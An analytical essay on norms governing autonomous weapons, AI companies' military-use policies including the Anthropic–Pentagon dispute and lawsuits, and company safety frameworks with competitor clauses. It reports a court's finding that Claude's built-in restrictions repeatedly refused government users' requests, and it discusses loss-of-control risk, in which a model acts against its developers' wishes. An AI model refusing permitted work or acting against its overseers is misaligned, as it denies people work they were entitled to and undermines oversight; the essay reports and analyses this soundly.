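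European governments feel the same pressure. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which states want limits but do not want to be more limited than their adversaries.

These claims are weaker than the ones about submarines or nuclear tests, because nobody says that China has broken a promise, only that it is building something or would probably cheat. The worry is still reasonable. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one overnight, and the Kargu-2 had both modes in the same airframe. But a rival cannot disprove a prediction of cheating by behaving well, so China could not satisfy the American commission, and Chinese officials can make the same prediction about the United States.

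Hicks made the most careful argument. She used China's numbers to justify building faster and said the new systems would follow the Pentagon's directive. A state that cites a rival's weapons to justify buying more of its own does not weaken a norm of human control unless it also cites them to justify taking people out of the decision.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and they have not adopted a protocol since 2003. In 2023 they asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*,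 2026). This left open whether the instrument would be binding.

As that mandate was running out, most states wanted to go further, though the count depends on the question. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", up from 156 for the previous year's resolution. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The 2026 resolution did not require the instrument to be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want binding rules and about a dozen that oppose them, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 supporters of binding rules there, according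 to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Just over 70 states had said they were ready to start from the existing draft, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 CCW parties among them. The campaign wants a treaty, so its counts are not neutral, but the UN vote also shows that most states want to negotiate an instrument.

Delegations brought different proposals to the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the issue, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The Straits Times reported that Britain, France and Germany would leave the legal status open, and that the United States wanted five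 years of talks towards a non-binding text. France and Germany had also joined 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. The two positions are compatible only if "strict" referred to the timetable. Russia had not announced a position.

Løvold (2026) describes the sequence of events in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but its wording then changed repeatedly.

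| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | To negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | To "negotiate" or to "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
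| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version of the wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and set a deadline of 2028. Russia had reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

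"Elaborate" is a stronger word than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate is weaker because of its noun. The cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, whereas the CCW has to produce an "instrument", which could be a list of good practices. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, which required only elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and accepted that others might see the glass as half empty. But the majority gave up the words "protocol", "binding" and "prohibitions" in a single night, and the United States and Russia can each still block the result in 2028.

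### Why the United States and Russia resisted

The United States mainly argues that the law of war already applies. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. An American statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), recommended cataloguing each design's risks and ways to reduce them, because engineers can adjust such assessments as they learn more. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023) reports that American officials called a ban premature and too narrow, since it would miss other dangerous military uses of AI. The second objection still looks sound, because a treaty on drones would not have covered a program like Lavender, which only suggests targets.

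Russia has likewise argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how its forces keep control. This would let each government define human control as it likes. The position suits Russia, which is fighting a drone war and is short of trained pilots, although the United States, which is not in that situation, reached nearly the same conclusion.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) answers that existing law does not sufficiently address these weapons' particular risks. The law relies on somebody to judge whether an attack is lawful, and it is hard to say who did so if a drone picks a target three hours after launch, when the street below has filled with people. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. These weapons could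 then attack a tank, but not a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed. The proposal sensibly avoids the question of how much human control is enough. It would also outlaw the drones that both armies in Ukraine most want, which is probably why it made no progress in November.

### Whether an unsettled norm can erode

States have never agreed how many seconds an operator needs, or whether choosing an area amounts to choosing a target, so on those points there is not yet a norm that could erode. The theories of erosion don't fit well here because they start from a rule that someone challenges. The United States and Russia argue that nobody needs to write a rule, rather than that a rule is bad or doesn't apply to them.

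Governments agree much more on a core of human control, though that core can erode. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and no major government openly defends a weapon that kills people with nobody answerable for it. STM's change of language is modest evidence that this core has some force. The company had advertised an autonomous mode but stressed the operator's role after UN experts accused it, and companies seldom play down a feature unless their customers' critics object to it.

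Support for the looser promises is moving in two directions. The number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year. Over a slightly longer period, endorsements of the REAIM texts fell from about 60 to 35, and the United States, which wrote the norm's most detailed military policy, stopped signing. If a norm's force depends on the relative power of its supporters, as Panke and Petersohn think, losing the United States matters more than gaining the other states. But the United States has not yet eroded its own promise. To do that, the Pentagon would have to repeal its directive, waive it routinely, or stretch "appropriate" to cover a weapon that its own officials would have rejected in 2023. Outsiders would easily notice only a repeal, because the department does not publish most of its reviews.

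A useful test will come when a government is caught using a weapon that selected its human victims on its own. If the government denies it or claims that an operator was watching, the core of the norm will remain intact. The core will have lost force too if the government says that no rule ever required an operator and the states that voted for negotiations do not object.

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Enough states support a treaty to make this possible. Without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would have the same weakness as those two bans from the start, and NATO members would surely ask for a provision like Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty so that they could keep fighting alongside American forces. States would also have to settle what counts as assistance when the weapon is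 partly software, such as whether a member may pass targeting data to an ally's drones or sell the ally the program that flies them.

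## AI companies' limits on military use

A company that sells AI models can set stricter limits on their use than any government has accepted. It does this in a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers agree to when they sign up. In 2023 the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Google each banned either military work or weapons. By 2025 all three had made their models available to American defence agencies.

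### How the published rules changed

| Company and date | Before | After | How the limit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" | New wording |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | Same words, with an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors | Exception for chosen partners |
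| Google, February 2025 | No weapons "whose principal purpose" is to injure people | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law | Open repeal |

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use without announcing the change. The Intercept reported the deletion two days after the new policy took effect, in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix said the company wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply". He would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

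OpenAI also had a more specific reason. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used software, and told Verdict that the old policy left unclear whether such work was allowed. NBC San Diego reported that an OpenAI executive described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". The complaint was fair, because a rule against helping to protect a power grid from hackers is too broad. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions.

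OpenAI soon had to read the new wording broadly. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on systems that defend against drones. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, but a machine for shooting down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense. A later version of the policy, *Usage Policies* (2025), bars customers from automating "high-stakes decisions" in national security without human review. OpenAI had gone from excluding a kind of customer to regulating how that customer uses the product, which is harder for outsiders to check. The chemical weapons ban similarly moved from devices to purposes.

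Meta allowed some military use of Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, without changing the licence that prohibited it. It announced that American defence agencies and firms such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use the models, arguing that this would help the United States stay ahead in AI. It soon extended the exception to close American allies.

Google's ban dated from 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's software to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. When it openly removed the promise, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This resembles a first-mover claim but is weaker than most, because Google did not say that a rival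 had broken a similar promise.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic never banned military work outright. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

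In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that restricting AI to lawful uses was an inadequate safeguard against it because the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

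His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were not reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without changing its principles if it came to trust a later model, which made the limit more like a manufacturer's warning than the ban that campaigners want from governments.

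On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company as a danger while also treating its product as indispensable. He refused publicly on the 26th.

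At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then ordered the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amodei had said in his statement that the label was reserved for American adversaries and had never before been applied to an American company.

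The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### What the rivals signed

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract allowed their use for all lawful purposes and specified that the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

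That condition adds no limits beyond those the Pentagon already sets for itself, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on human judgment. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo.

OpenAI replied, reasonably, that it would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared employees involved, whereas Anthropic relied on contract terms that it could not enforce by technical means. A weak promise backed by some technical control might restrain a customer more than a strong promise without any. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing what the filters block and whether OpenAI would use them if the military objected.

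Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a similar agreement. According to the report, the agreement stated that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with a larger group that included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

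Some rivals' contracts therefore kept the words "surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" but gave the customer the power to decide what they meant. This is a version of the redefinition route in which nobody has to propose a narrower definition, because the parties agree in advance whose interpretation counts.

### Who should set the limits

The government mainly argues that elected officials, and those who answer to them, should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass a law or cut a budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander using models from five suppliers would have to follow five sets of rules, some of them vague and all open to change by companies with their own interests.

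Michael also had a practical complaint. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile would not see it that way.

Anthropic accepted most of the principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed on the narrower question of whether a company may decline to sell its product for a particular purpose. Companies often do this. For example, a firm that makes lorry tyres can refuse to certify them for aircraft without claiming authority over how the air force operates.

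The comparison is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic was making a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid. It's also weaker when one supplier is hard to replace. Anthropic was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, so its refusal mattered more in practice than a refusal by one of ten equal competitors. But this is a reason to buy from more suppliers, as the Pentagon then did, not to punish the one that refused.

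Democratic authority also does not settle which uses are wise. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, which would then bind xAI and OpenAI as well. Until it does, permitting "any lawful use" leaves the choice of which uses to allow mostly to the department that wants to use the model.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a label under a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010. In Washington, it challenged a second label under a 2018 supply-chain law.

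Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. She also found no authority for making contractors boycott the company.

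Technical evidence was important to Lin's ruling. Michael had warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or turn it off. The government then changed its argument, saying it feared that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. She noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

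The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second label. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, the judges traced the label to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the California court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

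At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, she and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing dangers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

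The rulings concern different laws and different penalties, so they conflict less than they appear to. Both courts still had to say why the government acted. Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a uniform maker should have to stop using it for payroll, so Lin's account is more convincing on those wider penalties. On the narrower label, the majority's reasoning would cover almost any AI supplier, because every current model is unpredictable and sometimes refuses requests. That leaves distrust of Anthropic itself as the only difference between it and the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

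The government's conduct makes that distrust harder to believe. Lin cites news reports that in April, weeks after the label, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. At the start of December 2026, the label under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of Pentagon systems, while Lin's ruling blocked the wider government ban and the boycott by contractors.

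### How a model gets past its maker's terms

The California case shows how little a company may know about what its military customers do. Lin called Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies also had to accept Anthropic's terms. The terms therefore worked a little like a treaty's assistance clause, but without inspectors.

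News reports in February 2026 said that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, apparently this one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Nothing shows that the raid broke the terms. But a supplier that has to ask a contractor how its product was used will struggle to detect a breach, and in this case the question was treated as evidence that Anthropic was hostile.

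Militaries can also use an AI company's models through a cloud provider. OpenAI's models are available on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and documents that journalists obtained in 2025 showed that the Israeli military used them there. By March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI systems was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Soldiers used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could compare with the army's own targeting systems. The reports did not show a model choosing a target. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which may well be true, because the military's contract was with Microsoft. OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use two months before the March 2024 peak, and this use would plainly have violated the old wording, whoever held the contract.

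An allied military can also break the terms of the company that supplies it directly. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the army had used Microsoft technology to harm people. After the news report, the company opened a second review, and on 25 September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

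Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit is the clearest case of a large technology company enforcing its terms against a friendly army. Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers and could switch services off. It said it had relied on its own business records without reading the customer's data, and it credited the press with information it could not have obtained itself. The effect was limited because the unit had reportedly moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the press story appeared, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

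When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, and the company cannot cut off their access. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. There is no public evidence that Chinese forces put ChatBIT into service.

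Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies days after those papers drew press attention. Its best argument was that the ban had not stopped a military that ignored it, and so mainly restrained the ones that obeyed. This is uncomfortable for anyone who favours usage policies, because the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any licence term on an open model. It also gives companies a reason to decide about military use before publishing the weights, while they still have a choice.

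For its maker, a closed model on a classified network is similar to an open one. Anthropic could not watch or recall Claude inside the Pentagon, just as Meta could not recall Llama from Beijing. Anthropic could still withhold the next version, and the government's final argument in California was about that version.

### What staff, customers and courts could change

Employees had their greatest success in 2018, when Google gave up Maven, and have had less since. Google's staff did not prevent the 2025 repeal, and several hundred of them signed a letter against classified military work shortly before the reported April 2026 agreement. In 2018, AI researchers had fewer rivals, and Google had less to lose by turning the Pentagon down.

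OpenAI responded to pressure more quickly. After its Pentagon deal, many users deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, OpenAI amended the contract to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned anyway. The amendment tightened the wording on surveillance but left the clause on autonomous weapons tied to the Pentagon's own policy.

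Microsoft employees had protested for months against the company's Israeli contracts, and Microsoft fired several of the protesters. The company acted on Unit 8200 only after newspapers published evidence, so the protests probably helped mainly by making the story harder to ignore.

More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The penalties therefore mattered to other suppliers, which could see that keeping a limit on military use might lose them civilian customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in Washington, while their employers were supplying the Pentagon.

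The courts have spared Anthropic some of the punishment but have not protected its limits on military use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling does not require it to accept a supplier's restrictions. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon can keep buying models from companies that have agreed to allow any lawful use.

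## AI companies' safety frameworks

Unlike a limit on military use, which governs what a company's customers may do, a safety framework governs what the company itself may build and release. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues' *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research institute.

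### From capability test to release

Staff first test what a model can do, for example whether it could guide someone with a science degree through making a biological weapon. They compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which the company has decided a model needs stronger protection. If the model has reached it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security to prevent thieves from copying the model. Executives then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

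The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July assigns these steps as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Staff and some outsiders evaluate the model's capabilities and behaviour | Anthropic's own experts |
| Threshold | Anthropic judges whether the model could, for instance, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Experts draft the assessment; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it |
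| Safeguards | Anthropic keeps filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its present ones | The same two executives |
| Release | A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains why the benefits justify the remaining risks | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks |
| Changes to the policy | Anthropic publishes the new text and a log of changes | The two executives propose; the board approves after consulting the trust |

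The trust is a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors. It can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but the reviewers can only criticise. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders.

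Anthropic has repeatedly changed its safety framework. In October 2024 it stopped committing to particular tests in advance and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it announced that it had put that standard into effect. In 2026 it rewrote the threshold for AI-accelerated research three times.

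Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good. For example, it said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also logged the changes publicly, whereas OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without an announcement. But a company that is about to miss a standard can lower it, and the framework will still look intact to anyone who does not compare versions.

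### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, in the section on marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to whatever already exists. The framework drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

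The table gives Anthropic's wording of July 2026 and, for the other companies, the wording that Williams and colleagues recorded in October 2025.

| Company | When rivals matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its own, if it confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival |
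| Anthropic | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or every close rival has strong safeguards | Anthropic will delay its own models until it has a strong safety case or matches those rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have weaker security | Google may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | The model does not reach Meta's critical threshold |
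| Microsoft | Available tools, including downloadable models, offer similar help | Microsoft takes into account how much its model adds |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools offer similar help | Amazon looks for a material increase over them |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define their risk thresholds by comparison with what is already possible without their own models. If a rival recklessly released a dangerous model, these thresholds could rise without any change to their wording. Under Meta's test, if two companies released equally dangerous models at once, each could say that the catastrophe would have been possible without its own model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

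### How a competitor clause can raise total risk

The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, filters on an equally capable model stop only people who don't know about the unprotected one. The company that adds filters also has to pay for them, and may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but argue that a company can rarely know that it is true. The company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Companies struggle to evaluate even their own models. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to underestimate them.

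Even with perfect information, total risk would stay the same only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Accidents are different, because a model that gives harmful medical advice does more damage as more people use it. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. According to the brief, if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two can roughly double the chance.

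Small increases in risk can also add up. In a hypothetical example, two rival companies both start at a risk level of 100, and each is willing to accept 10% more risk than the other. One company goes to 110, its rival goes to 121, and the first then goes to 133. After five moves by each, the risk is about 259, or 2.6 times the starting level, although neither company ever took more than 10% more risk than its competitor.

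OpenAI's clause should prevent this by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI has to estimate the rival's risk. If both companies used this clause, and each kept its risk 5% below its estimate of the other's but overestimated that risk by 15%, each move would put one company's risk about 9% above the other's (1.15 × 0.95 = 1.0925). After ten moves, the risk would be 2.4 times as high.

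Williams and colleagues note that other industries seldom reason this way. No airline would persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. They are making a forecast, though, and report no case of a company using such a clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, had "not yet arisen".

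### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the protection was not ready.

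Anthropic's promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would use it only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

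On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy. (Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military contracts the same day, but no evidence connects the two.) The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections as a firm commitment. It moved to the industry recommendations the stronger security meant to stop governments from stealing a model, and it dropped the language that implied a pause.

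Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are strict or far behind. It promises to delay only "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is about to, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation includes a close race in which one company is careless, which is probably the most likely case. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

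Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need were ones no company could put in place alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

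Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said another reason for it was that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher recounts this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgments. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

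Kaplan's remark resembles the first-mover claims governments have made in war, but Anthropic was predicting that rivals would be careless, not accusing one of breaking a promise. It changed its rules in advance, although it did at least say what rivals could do to make it tighten its safeguards again.

Williams and Freund, who also work at GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and a report admitting high risk will not get the same attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. They say that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

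On the other side, they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise in its policy and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Those goals are not binding, but they have had some effect. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its filters in October 2026, almost three months early.

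With the revision, Anthropic withdrew from its old commitment openly, giving a date, a text and published reasons, much as states did when they left the Mine Ban Treaty. It disputed whether a duty to pause should bind one company alone, but still argued that strict safeguards should bind all companies. It did not claim that people had misunderstood the old commitment or that some model fell outside it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call the disagreement over the duty to pause a validity dispute, which they consider more dangerous than an argument over a single case. Whether it does lasting damage depends partly on how other companies use the precedent.

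### Narrow readings of a company's own rules

In the same month, OpenAI was accused of redefining a safety commitment. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher says that under the Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

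OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own over long periods. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, because a model that is good at hacking but can't carry out a long plan by itself is less likely to do serious harm against its developers' wishes. Misuse by its users is the greater worry.

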